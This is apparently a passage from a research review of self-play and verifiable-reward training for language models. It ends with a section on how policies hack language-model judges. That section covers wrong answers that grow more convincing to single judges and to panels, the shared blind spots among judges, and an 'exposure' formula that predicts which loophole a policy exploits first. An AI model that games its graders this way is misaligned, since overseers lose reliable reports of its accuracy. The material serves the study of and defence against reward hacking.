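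Using one model to both set and solve problems made R-Zero worse. By the third round, only 33% of its answer keys were right, and its maths score had been falling since the first round. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model becomes overconfident when it solves its own questions. Using two copies of the same model has limited benefit, because they still share most of their blind spots.

### Agreement on clean and broken problems

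Pu and colleagues tested whether agreement is always a bad reward. In some runs the solver was rewarded for matching Python's output, and in others its reward was the share of its 16 answers that agreed with each other. They also tested training with and without a gate that admitted a program only if it ran and gave the same output twice.

With the gate on, rewarding agreement raised accuracy from 14% to 67%, close to the 71% from rewarding the true output. With the gate off, accuracy fell below 1% under every reward tested. The solvers rewarded for agreement learned to give the same answer every time, and almost every answer was wrong. The solvers rewarded for true outputs failed because their pool filled with programs whose output changed from run to run, so the answer counted as correct depended partly on chance.

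The study repeated the experiment in a tiny language with 15 operators, where every valid program gives one whole number. Without the gate, rewarding agreement still lowered accuracy from 53% to 38% or 18%, depending on how the proposer earned its reward, while rewarding true outputs kept accuracy near its starting level. Pu and colleagues conclude that screening problems matters more than choosing the reward, and that no reward is enough without screening. The first claim fits their results well, but the second needs a qualification, because a correct reward did prevent the collapse in the tiny language, although the model learned little.

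When the gate let in 20% of the programs that should have failed, accuracy fell only from 67.4% to 65.1%, but when it let in 40%, accuracy fell to 0.4%. J, Rad and colleagues' measure of checker quality, was still 0.6 at 40%, so their theory would predict slower learning but no collapse. However, their theory assumes a fixed set of problems, while in self-play the bad problems that get in also affect what the proposer writes next.

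### Hiding a document from the solver

Most subjects have no equivalent of Python for checking answers, but they do have documents. In *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), the proposer reads a passage, writes a question about it and takes the answer from the text. The same model plays the solver, but in that role it sees only the question, not the passage.

The proposer's reward depends on v, the variance of the solver's results. When each result is 0 or 1, v is p(1 − p), and the reward is:

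exp(−(v − 0.25)² / 0.02)

The proposer's reward is 1 when half the answers are right and about 0.04 when all or none are. Two right answers out of eight earn 0.82. Guessing on four-option questions also gets two out of eight right on average, so a proposer could collect a good reward for multiple-choice questions that nobody could answer without the passage. The proposer is instructed to avoid such questions, but the reward formula doesn't penalize them.

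Liu and colleagues used SPICE to train four models on 20,000 documents. Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 35.8 to 44.9 on an average of maths and general reasoning tests, and the other three gained between 5.7 and 11.9 points. They also ran R-Zero and Absolute Zero on the same models, and both did worse than SPICE. Removing the documents from SPICE reduced the gains too. This is better evidence that the documents mattered than the comparison with the other two methods, because fewer other things changed.

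SPICE showed no collapse in its 640 training steps, and both roles kept improving. Questions from later proposers cut an early solver's pass rate from 55% to 35%, while later solvers raised the pass rate on an early proposer's questions from 55% to 85%.

An answer taken from the document can be wrong, either because the document is wrong or because the proposer misread it. But a misreading will probably produce an answer that the solver seldom gives, in which case every attempt at the question fails and the solver learns nothing from it. A majority vote is more dangerous because any wrong answer it picks is the one the solver gives most often.

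### Letting the model score itself

Requests for advice or an explanation often have no single answer to extract. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct both write such requests, as the proposer, and respond to them, as the solver. A separate reward model scored each response. The proposer's reward was the negative of the solver's average score, so the basic game was zero-sum and, unlike the other methods, had no built-in penalty for impossible requests.

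In some experiments, this degenerated: with one reward model, the solver learned to answer most requests in Python, whether or not that was helpful. Kuba and colleagues therefore added a score from the original Llama model, which rated each exchange on seven criteria, such as whether the request was clear and whether the response addressed it. Both players received this score, so the proposer was also rewarded for writing sensible requests. Kuba and colleagues report that training could then continue more or less indefinitely.

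The resulting model won 40.6% of comparisons with the original, with GPT-4o as the judge. The original would win about a third of comparisons with itself, because comparisons can also end in a tie. Training on an existing set of instructions gave 40.9%, so self-play did about as well without those instructions. Removing the self-score lowered the win rate only to 40.1%. The self-score is better seen as a safeguard against nonsense, though a policy can learn to exploit its own judgement as well as another judge's.

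### Building whole environments

The methods so far produce single questions, but an agent also needs practice at tasks with many steps, where each action changes what it can do next. In *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the proposer writes a whole environment as a Python program, including its starting state, the effect of each action and the win condition. It also writes a hint, and the solver plays with and without it. The proposer's reward is the difference between the solver's average scores in the two cases.

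The proposer's reward is the solver's score with the hint minus its score alone, so scores of 0.7 and 0.1 give a reward of 0.6. The reward is zero if the environment is impossible, because the hint can't help, or trivial, because the solver doesn't need it. This improves on using success rates alone because an environment that decides the winner by coin toss also gets no reward, since no hint can improve the odds. In R-Zero, its 50% success rate would get the full reward. The measure can still reward a useless task, such as naming an arbitrary number that the hint reveals. The hint raises the score a lot, but the solver learns nothing useful.

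With a 30-billion-parameter model, SPADE scored an average of 5.3 points higher than the best fixed-environment method across eight tests of maths, science, code and reasoning. The fixed-environment methods included one that used the 400 hand-built environments of *RLVE*. SPADE also did better than versions of itself that lacked at least one of documents, memory of earlier environments and a proposer that adapts. But the proposer writes the scoring code, so it can get the win condition wrong. Checking that the code runs would not catch this error, but the second implementation in *GAMESMITH* was designed to.

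In *Explorer-Zero*, Liu and colleagues avoid that risk by using environments that people have already built. The proposer sets a task by first reaching the outcome itself, and it saves the final state along with intermediate states that serve as checkpoints. A solver earns 1 if it reaches the final state, and otherwise earns the share of checkpoints it reached.

These partial rewards let the solver learn from tasks that it never completes. Suppose all eight attempts fail, and each failed attempt has a 50% chance of reaching no checkpoints, a 30% chance of reaching one and a 20% chance of reaching two. The chance that all eight earn the same reward is 0.5⁸ + 0.3⁸ + 0.2⁸, or about 0.4%, compared with 100% under a win-or-lose reward. However, the formula also gives a reward of 1 to an agent that reaches every checkpoint and then spoils the final state.

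The main comparison was with Self-Challenging, in which a fixed model writes the tasks and the code that checks them. With 4-billion-parameter agents, Explorer-Zero scored 18.7 points higher than Self-Challenging in a simulated household and 7.2 points higher in a simulated science lab. In AppWorld, a set of simulated apps, a 30-billion-parameter agent completed 59.7% of tasks with Explorer-Zero, 51.9% with Self-Challenging, and 62.7% after training on human-written tasks. Most of the benefit came from tasks with several dependent steps, as one would expect if the checkpoints caused it.

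Finer rewards also made a large difference in *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), which trains a model to turn written planning problems into mathematical ones and uses an optimisation program to check the results. The full method averaged 81.6% across six benchmarks. With a win-or-lose reward for the solver, it averaged 68.0%, no better than the 69.1% it reached without training the solver at all.

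### What "zero data" leaves out

Absolute Zero and R-Zero both describe themselves as learning from zero data, which is true only in the sense that nobody supplied problems and answers for this stage of training. The starting model had already learned from a vast amount of human text, and the size of the gains depended heavily on which model was used. Qwen3-4B-Base, which appears in several of these studies, also improved a lot after playing the small games in *SPIRAL*, so some of its gain here may likewise come from using abilities it already had.

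The starting model also limits the range of problems. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) asked several models to write 1,000 requests without any examples, then estimated how many distinct kinds of request each set contained. DeepSeek-V4 scored 12.0 and GPT-5.5 scored 11.1, while the best method that drew on 175 requests from an existing collection scored 29.1. A small amount of outside data can therefore make the problems much more varied.

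The source of the answers is another input. Python provides a correct output for any program that runs reliably, and did so even in the experiments that rewarded agreement, because the gate had to run each program. SPICE uses documents, Language Self-Play uses a reward model, and Explorer-Zero uses simulators that people built. R-Zero comes closest to having no outside source, and its answer keys deteriorated the most. Even with R-Zero, Huang and colleagues needed tests with known answers to see that the third round was the best place to stop.

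Self-play can still reduce the need for labelled problems or make them more useful. Training Qwen3-4B-Base on an existing set of labelled maths problems gave an average score of 49.0, and two rounds of R-Zero beforehand raised this to 51.3. A third round lowered it to 49.6. The 8B model benefited from all three rounds, and its average rose from 53.2 to 56.8.

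## How far do checkable wins skew what models learn?

Nearly all the training games described so far use mathematics, programming or games with exact rules, because a program can decide who won. Many researchers worry that developers put more effort into tasks that are easy to check, so models become better at those tasks than at everything else. Verifier's law predicts roughly this.

The claim that checkable wins skew what models learn combines three others. *Skewed effort* means developers spend more on checkable tasks than the value of those tasks justifies. Testing this requires figures on both spending and value. *Skewed ability* means models are worse at work that is hard to check. The best test is to train copies of one model with different rewards and score every copy on both checkable and hard-to-check work. *Skewed measurement* means most tests cover checkable work and so give a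 distorted picture of what models can do. Researchers can detect this by grading the same work twice, once with a quick check and once with care.

Training mostly on tasks with checkable answers doesn't necessarily skew a model's abilities towards those tasks. A developer could train a model almost entirely on maths and code and still end up with one that writes well, if the skills transfer to writing.

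### Where the effort goes

There is fairly good evidence that developers have put more effort into tasks that are easy to check. Barber and Denain gathered answers for Epoch AI from 18 people at AI labs and at the start-ups that sell them training environments. Environments for maths and code came first, and one researcher said they are still the most numerous. The main growth area is now office work, such as filing an expense report or building a pivot table in a copy of Excel. One founder expected rapid growth because labs look for tasks that are valuable and quantifiable.

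Those two motives are hard to separate. Programming is a huge market, so labs would probably spend a lot on it even if code were hard to check. Maths is a better test, because its problems are very easy to check but few customers need competition problems solved. One interviewee thought maths might be shrinking as a share of the work, and a founder said maths tasks are easy to create but don't transfer as well to other abilities. These are individual impressions, but they suggest easy checking alone doesn't keep labs spending on a subject.

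Developers can also pay to make a task checkable. Interviewees put the usual price at $200 to $2,000 per task, and one mentioned about $300,000 for a good replica of a product like Slack. Mechanize, a company in this market, estimates that labs spend about $2,400 on computing per task during training, so a task with a well-built checker can be worth its price. But some office work is hard to check this way, since a replica of presentation software can be used to confirm that slides exist but not that they are persuasive.

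The boom in rebuilding old video games in October 2026 shows how quickly effort can move to a task whose results are easy to check. *Decompiling* a game means reconstructing its source code from the finished program. In the strictest version, hobbyists compile the new code and compare the result with the original byte for byte, so the old game serves as the answer key. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* credits the boom to this answer key as well as to better AI. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* describes a rebuild of Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2 in which 83% of the functions match exactly. The developer worked on it for three months, according to Heumann's *500+ Billion Tokens Later* (2026).

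Some people began pursuing the score for its own sake. The website decomp.dev displayed how much of each game people had rebuilt. Koebler (2026) reported in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* that the site announced its closure in October. Its administrator wrote that the progress figure used to motivate volunteers, but that AI had turned the work into "a hollow numbers game". The figure also omits things that volunteers care about, such as readability. Compilers usually discard comments and variable names, so unreadable code can match the original just as well as code that a hobbyist could easily modify.

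The boom is only indirect evidence about training. The agents could compare their work with the original as they went, and a model that can compare and retry will do better wherever a comparison exists. An easy-to-run checker can therefore make a model's abilities look uneven even if its training was balanced.

### Separating the prompts from the reward

A model trained on maths usually differs from one trained on conversation in both its prompts and its reward, so it is hard to tell which caused a difference in ability. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, varied the two separately. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base with the same algorithm, each on 5,000 prompts of one type: competition maths, questions from many subjects (mostly science and engineering), or open-ended chat requests.

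One type of reward checked the final answer against a stored one, using a program for maths and a small language model for the other subjects. The other type came from a reward model trained on human preferences, which scored the whole response without using a stored answer. Chat requests have no stored answers, so only the reward model could score the responses to them.

The table gives scores on maths (MATH-500), code (HumanEval) and two tests of open-ended requests, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. For the last two, a language model compares each response with one from a reference model, and the score is the share of comparisons won. AlpacaEval 2 adjusts this share for response length.

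| Prompts | Reward | MATH-500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Maths | Stored answer | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Many subjects | Stored answer | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Maths | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Many subjects | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Half maths, half chat | Reward model | 78.6 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
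| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The prompts and reward made little difference to performance on maths and code. The copy of the model trained on chat did nearly as well as the one trained on maths problems with stored answers, although it scored lower on the harder AIME problems (11.7 against 14.3).

On open-ended requests, the differences were large. With stored answers, the AlpacaEval score reached only 29.9 or 35.1, depending on the prompts. More checkable data didn't seem to help, since another team's model, trained on 46 times as many questions from many subjects, scored 30.3. With the reward model, the score was 34.3 with maths prompts and 61.2 with chat prompts.

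Switching from stored answers to the reward model added 4.4 points on maths prompts and 12.7 on questions from many subjects. A likely reason is that responses to a competition problem differ mainly in whether the answer is right, while an explanation in economics or history can be good or bad in many ways.

The copies trained on stored answers improved a lot, though Yin and colleagues stress how far they fell behind. Training on maths with stored answers raised the AlpacaEval score by 25.6 points, which is 45% of the gain from chat training. On Arena-Hard the share was 71%. As with training on games, part of this may come from a base model learning to give complete, usable answers. Still, the results look more like partial transfer than a skill confined to mathematics.

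Further maths training can undo some of the gains from chat training. When Yin and colleagues trained the chat-trained copy on maths with stored answers, its AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2 to 52.2, although its Arena-Hard score barely changed. Training on maths first and chat second gave 83.2 on MATH-500, the highest of the 4-billion-parameter runs, and 80.3 on Arena-Hard, but only 48.8 on AlpacaEval. Developers can therefore reduce the skew by mixing in chat prompts, though they may lose a little performance on either maths or chat.

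The open-ended scores depend on model judges. Yin and colleagues used an older Qwen model as the main judge, then rejudged three of the copies with Gemini 3.8 Flash. With Gemini, the AlpacaEval gap between chat training and maths training with stored answers shrank from 31.3 points to 13.0, but under both judges the chat copy won more than twice as often as the maths copy. It also kept its lead on Arena-Hard when the scoring discounted length and formatting. No person rated the responses, and the judges and the reward model may share preferences that users don't have.

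The finding that the reward hardly matters for maths may partly reflect the use of Qwen models, some of which improve on MATH-500 even with random rewards. None of the eight main training set-ups used random rewards as a control. However, Yin and colleagues report the same overall pattern in a Llama model. On AIME, the trained Qwen copies also solved more problems than the original when each had 32 attempts, so training did more than make the model's usual solutions more frequent.

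### Different reasons a task is hard to check

An experiment like this divides tasks into checkable and open-ended, but tasks can be hard to check for quite different reasons.

| Difficulty | Example | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Checking is expensive | Finding every loophole in a long contract | Paying experts to check a sample |
| The result comes late | Forecasting an election or planning a business strategy | Grading old attempts after the outcome |
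| The result depends on many other things | Designing one part of a complex product | Testing the part separately |
| People want different things | Writing a story or choosing a fridge | Asking the person it is for |
| There are no clear criteria | Deciding whether a research plan asks the right question | Agreeing on criteria, if possible |
| The test is dangerous | Finding a way to control a far more capable AI | Finding a safer test that predicts the result |

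The third difficulty is working out which part caused a result, which is easy to overlook when the result itself is obvious. Suppose a product needs all of its 100 parts to work, and each works 99% of the time. The product will fail 63% of the time, but after a failure the chance that any particular part was faulty is less than 2%. Rewarding a part's designer only when the whole product works would therefore give a very noisy signal of that part's quality.

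Expensive checks are probably the easiest of these problems to solve, because a developer can pay for more of them or find a cheaper method. Results that arrive late can also be used as rewards. A company could save its AI's forecasts, wait for the events, and train on the outcomes. This would be slow, but no judge would have to guess which forecasts were good.

Tasks without clear criteria are harder to supervise, especially if people tend to make the same mistakes in judging them. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) calls these "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks". Its examples come from estimating the chance that a new AI agent is scheming (roughly, secretly working against its developers). As with answer keys, consistent mistakes by the judges would do more damage than random ones.

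*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute, describes the last difficulty. The obvious way to test whether a method can control a superintelligent system is to build such a system, but that could be disastrous if the method fails, and better judges or more money wouldn't make the test safe.

Models could become very good at reviewing contracts and forecasting while making little progress on tasks without clear criteria, so it is misleading to ask whether AI is bad at "hard-to-check work" in general.

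### When solving the problem isn't the goal

Even in mathematics, a perfect checker may not reward what mathematicians want. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) contains a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Howlett reports in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* that the declaration appeared a week after AI solved one of the field's biggest open problems. The signatories accept that AI can now solve major problems, but call solving them "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

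According to the declaration, solving a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed, simplified and eventually put into textbooks. If AI companies produce solutions faster than anyone can do this work, the number of solved problems can rise without a matching rise in understanding. Similarly, right guesses in the password game stopped being useful evidence once the hint-giver spelled the word backwards.

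Models may also be skewed towards some kinds of mathematical problem. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* describes an August 2026 post by the mathematician Timothy Gowers. A model can keep guessing until it finds a counterexample, because a single case is enough to refute a general claim, whereas a proof must cover every case. Gowers added that models can also prove difficult statements, so the difference is at most a matter of degree.

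Gowers agreed with much of the declaration but didn't sign it. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (Gowers, 2026), he argued that mathematicians fall along a spectrum, with people who solve problems in order to understand at one end and people who want understanding because it helps them solve problems at the other. A solved problem is much closer to the second group's goal.

Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) contains other objections. Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't fully understood, and that standards of understanding have changed before. Levent Doğan, a mathematician at LMU in Munich, agrees that understanding matters, but notes that universities have long rewarded people for how many papers they publish. Doğan also questions the assumption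 that AI will become excellent at proofs without improving at the rest of mathematics.

Doğan may be right, but a proof checker alone provides little training signal for explanation, because Lean accepts an unreadable proof as readily as a clear one. Teaching a model to explain its proofs would probably need another reward, and the results from Yin and colleagues suggest that a reward model could provide one without much loss in mathematical ability.

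### The case that skills spread

If training on checkable tasks improves other abilities, focusing effort on them does much less harm. Columbia News' *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* describes enormous investment by part of the industry in theorem proving, based on the belief that it is key to more general reasoning.

Yin and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that maths training improves other skills. Training on maths with stored answers raised the HumanEval score by 24.4 points, although the maths prompts included almost no programming. It also raised both open-ended scores. Castelvecchi (2026) reports in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* that many advances in mathematics came from general-purpose models without special mathematical training. This suggests that broad ability helps with specialised work, but it is weaker evidence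 that maths training improves other skills. Developers of general-purpose models often include maths problems in their reinforcement learning, so those models don't show what would happen without maths training.

There is also evidence that models have improved in ways that are hard to check. The administrator of decomp.dev had good reason to resent AI, but still wrote that recent models were much better at following complex instructions and writing natural code. A byte comparison doesn't reward natural code, so those gains must have had another source, possibly transfer, training with human preferences or larger models.

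On balance, the evidence suggests that training on checkable wins moderately skews what models can do. Such training seems to help with a wide range of work, but in the one controlled comparison it helped much less with conversation than training on conversation did. That experiment used small models and short, single responses, so the skew in the largest models could be smaller or larger.

### Measuring progress without an answer key

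The skew in measurement is easier to see. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, extrapolates the length of tasks that AI can complete, but only for tasks that are easily verified and self-contained. Such trends don't measure how quickly AI is improving at research planning or advice.

Tests that are easy to score can also overstate ability in a checkable subject, as METR's review of agents' code showed. In other cases, they can hide progress. If one model completes 5% of a long research task and its successor completes 60%, a pass-or-fail test gives both zero. The next model may then seem to gain the ability suddenly, although progress was steady.

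Methods for training models on uncheckable tasks are also hard to test, because without known answers researchers can't tell whether a judge's verdicts are right. They therefore tend to test these methods on maths or other questions with stored answers, and hide the answers from the judge. Huang and colleagues, for example, tested R-Zero on maths.

These tests are good at exposing weak methods. If a judge misses obvious errors in mathematics, people need strong evidence before trusting it with a business strategy. But a judge that does well in mathematics may still fail on the strategy, because it can't work out the answer itself and compare, as it often can with a maths problem. People's shared biases may also matter much more when the criteria are unclear. The note for the UK institute's alignment team raises the similar question of how far AI safety research that looks good on measurable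 goals helps with goals that are hard to measure.

Researchers could learn more from tasks that are hard to check but eventually have an answer. They could ask a judge to rate forecasts now and compare its ratings with the outcomes later. For tasks that are expensive to judge, they could pay experts for a small number of careful verdicts. At an hour each, 400 verdicts would take one expert ten working weeks. Most training runs need far more verdicts than that, but 400 are enough to estimate the error rate of a judge that is wrong 20% of the time to within about 4 percentage points. The estimate would be only as good as the experts, so this approach is least useful for tasks where they can't agree on what counts as a good answer.

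## What goes wrong when a language model declares the winner?

Experts can't judge enough answers for training, so many developers use a language model as the judge. Without an answer key, the judge can only assess whether an answer looks right, and a policy can learn to produce answers that look right without being right.

### The gap between passing and being right

Call the policy's accuracy a, the judge's false-positive rate FPR and its false-negative rate FNR. The judge passes most of the right answers and some of the wrong ones:

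pass rate = a × (1 − FNR) + (1 − a) × FPR

Subtracting a gives the amount by which the judge overstates the policy's accuracy:

gap = (1 − a) × FPR − a × FNR

A judge's false-positive rate can't exceed 1, so the judge can overstate a policy's accuracy, a, by at most 1 − a. That limit is 5 percentage points for a policy that is right 95% of the time and 80 points for one that is right 20% of the time.

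Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured these quantities with Qwen3-4B on grade-school maths problems. Before training, the model answered 20.9% of the problems correctly. Acting as its own judge, it accepted 96.4% of its right answers and 65.1% of its wrong ones. The formula gives a pass rate of 0.209 × 0.964 + 0.791 × 0.651 = 0.716, which matches Zhou's measurement. So the judge overstated accuracy by 51 percentage points before the model had been trained on its verdicts.

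### More convincing mistakes

In each round of training, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and judged them. Zhou then trained it to make the answers it had accepted more likely and the ones it had rejected less likely. Zhou used the true answers only to measure accuracy.

After two rounds, the pass rate on 1,319 test problems had risen from 0.716 to 0.938, while accuracy had gone from 0.209 to 0.202. The gap between them was 0.735, close to its ceiling of 0.791. The number of wrong answers had barely changed, but the original judge accepted many more of them.

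Zhou found that these answers were mostly tidy solutions with arithmetic errors, rather than gibberish or appeals to the judge. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, gives an example from a similar experiment. Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The policy correctly worked out that they drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but it gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and a judge with 7 billion parameters accepted the answer.

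To check whether the judge caused the inflation, Zhou repeated the training with the true answers as the reward. The gap hardly moved, and accuracy rose by only 3 points, so the method could not have taught the model much arithmetic even with a perfect checker. The rise in the pass rate is therefore stronger evidence against the judge than the lack of progress in accuracy is. When Zhou used Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, the inflation appeared in only three of five runs.

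Accuracy was low partly because Zhou made the policy return a bare answer with a short trace and turned off its extended reasoning. When the model could reason at length, it started at 83.6% on a related test, and the gap after training was only 8.6 points. The judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers, but there were few of them. Some tasks are hard enough to expose the problem without restricting reasoning. On recent programming problems, a smaller Qwen model that reasoned freely was right 30% of the time, and its own verdicts overstated its accuracy by 27.5 points before any training.

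### Why a panel shares the blind spot

One possible remedy is to require several judges to all agree. Zhou gave the policy's wrong answers to judges from other companies and to a larger Qwen model. The table comes from one of the three training runs.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the policy's own model | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
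| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all of which must accept | 44% | 55% |

The policy had trained only against its own verdicts, but its mistakes became more convincing to every judge. The panel did little better than Llama alone, accepting an average of 65% of the wrong answers after training across the three runs.

If the judges made mistakes independently, the panel's false-positive rate would be the product of the three judges' rates, or 24% before training and 47% after. The real rates are higher because all three judges respond to how plausible the answer looks. Suppose half of the wrong answers are plausible, and each judge accepts 90% of those but only 10% of the rest. Each judge alone then accepts half of the wrong answers. Three independent judges would jointly accept 12.5%, but these three jointly accept about 36%, nearly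 all of them plausible. If training then makes 90% of the wrong answers plausible, the panel accepts 66%.

Zhou proves that any voting rule has this weakness if an extra vote to accept never hurts an answer and each judge is more likely to accept an answer the more plausible it is. Training against the panel raised the share of wrong answers the panel accepted from 41% to 73%, and a 14-billion-parameter judge that was not used in training also accepted more wrong answers.

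Other researchers have measured how much a panel's votes are worth. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical, the panel carries about as much information as this many independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges built from five open models, so the ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges. Stronger judges made fewer errors but shared more of them. GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies and were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their correlation was 0.56, and all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

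The formula also implies that adding judges soon stops helping, because the total can never exceed 1/ρ. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine were worth 2.2 independent judges, and adding more similar judges could never raise that above 2.6. On all three sets of questions, the best single judge matched or beat the panel. Weighting the votes more cleverly recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy. People often disagree about such sentences, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. But Kohli found much the same on a test that asks which of two responses is better.

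Both studies used fixed sets of answers. In training, the policy moves towards whatever the judges jointly accept, so a panel may help even less. A designer also can't rely on disagreement between judges as a warning. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that an error shared by every judge changes the panel's average score without making the judges disagree.

### Making the judge answer first

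Zhou also told the judge to solve the problem itself before scoring and to reject the policy's answer if unsure, but the judge still accepted 71.9% of the policy's wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own final answer before comparing the two, and accepted the policy's answer only if they matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, even though the judge could see the policy's answer throughout.

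The size of the fall makes sense if the judge reaches its answer independently. An independent judge accepts a wrong answer from the policy only by making the same mistake, so its false-positive rate can't exceed its own error rate. This judge solved 93% of the problems, which puts the limit at about 7%. A rate of 71.9% is so far above that limit that seeing the policy's answer must have influenced the judge's verdicts.

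Psychologists call this influence anchoring. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which people estimated what percentage of the UN's member countries were African. Those who had just seen a wheel stop at 10 guessed 25%, while those who had seen it stop at 65 guessed 45%. Anchoring can also affect people who check a machine's work. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* describes an experiment by Agudo and colleagues in which people who saw a system's assessment first usually agreed with it, even when it was wrong.

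The remedy also works as a reward. Zhou trained the policy with a judge that solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer, and the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. The new reward prevented the inflation, but the policy's accuracy at maths stayed about the same.

In effect, the judge is writing an answer key, so a designer could get most of the benefit with less computation by having it solve each problem once, storing the answer and using an ordinary answer matcher. As is usual with answer keys, a policy that makes the same mistakes as the judge will be rewarded for them. The method also needs a task with a single answer that can be matched, which rules out essays and advice.

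The judge must be able to find that answer as well. Zhou tested this by having a small Qwen model write 16 programs for each of 120 problems and having a judge choose one per problem. An 8-billion-parameter judge overstated the chosen programs' success by 38 points, but by only 23 when it wrote its own solution first. For a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, writing one first raised the overstatement from 59 points to 64. The grade-school experiment was an easy case because the judge could solve 93% of the problems, while the restricted policy solved about 20%. The method helps least on problems that no available judge can solve, which is where designers most need help.

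### Does a stronger judge hold out longer?

Wang tested whether a policy fools a judge more quickly when it is closer to the judge in capability, or whether the judge's own quality matters more. He trained policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school maths against judges that did not change during training, in 12 pairings of policy and judge.

Two comparisons that Wang chose in advance went against the idea that a larger gap between judge and policy slows the rise in false positives. One compared a 3-billion-parameter judge that was 6.3 times the size of its policy with a 7-billion-parameter judge that was 4.9 times the size of its policy. The first pair also had the larger gap in measured skill, but the 3-billion judge's false-positive rate rose halfway from its starting value to 100% in about 26 steps, while the 7-billion judge's took about 90.

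The eventual severity of hacking correlated more strongly with the judge's quality than with the capability gap. Wang measured quality as the chance that a judge scores a random right answer above a random wrong one, using the policy's answers from before training. Across the 12 pairings, the rank correlation with severity was −0.69 for judge quality (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14) and −0.30 for the capability gap, with an interval that included zero. Wang acknowledges that 12 pairings are too few to show that one explanation is better than the other.

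The study also didn't test a judge much weaker than the policy, the case that most worries people who hope to supervise very capable models. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well as the policy did. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that weakening a single judge, without a debate, speeds up hacking. But weakening a judge also reduces its lead over the policy, so this result fits both explanations.

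Within a model family, the larger judge stayed more reliable, but size was a poor guide to quality across families. Among judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the false-positive rate eventually rose, on average, 37% of the way to 100% for a Qwen judge, 67% for a Llama judge and 85% for an OLMo judge. A designer should therefore test a judge on the policy's own answers instead of choosing it by size.

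Training with a weak judge could make a policy less accurate. Under the smallest OLMo judge, the 0.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 2%, while the judge came to accept every answer. No pairing of policy and judge gained more than 4 points on average. When the reward was based on the true answers, the larger policy gained 5.4 points and the smaller one gained 2.2, though the smaller gain could have been chance.

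Accuracy on the training attempts rose in most pairings, which could easily mislead a developer. Wang checked four pairings and found that the policies were mostly giving their usual answer more consistently. When each policy gave its most likely answer to new problems, accuracy hardly changed.

### Predicting which weakness a policy will find

A judge may have many weaknesses, and a designer would like to know which one to fix. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, argue that it isn't enough to know what the judge accepts, because training can reinforce only what the policy already writes. They define the *exposure* of an exploit as the number of rewards it should earn per training step at the start:

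exposure = attempts per step × share of attempts that use the exploit × share of those the judge accepts

Their runs had 256 attempts per step. If the policy uses one exploit in 2% of attempts and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, its exposure is about 3.1 accepted uses per step. If the policy uses another in 0.5% of attempts and the judge accepts it 90% of the time, its exposure is about 1.2. The policy should therefore take up the first exploit sooner, even though the judge accepts the second at a higher rate.

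Lyu and colleagues tested this on 14 known kinds of worthless answer, such as a claim to be correct with no working. The judges accepted some of these even though they had the right answer to compare with. The policy rarely wrote such answers on its own, so the researchers added them to its earlier training in varying amounts. Hacking took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs. The exploit the policy had been most exposed to came first in all 12, while the one the judge accepted most often came first in only 6.

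Every case occurred on hard problems because of how the policy learns. At the start, vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of all attempts on hard problems and nearly two-thirds on easy ones, so an accepted exploit scored much further above its group's average on hard problems. After the method divided by the spread of rewards, an accepted exploit pushed the policy about 2.6 times as strongly on hard problems as on easy ones.

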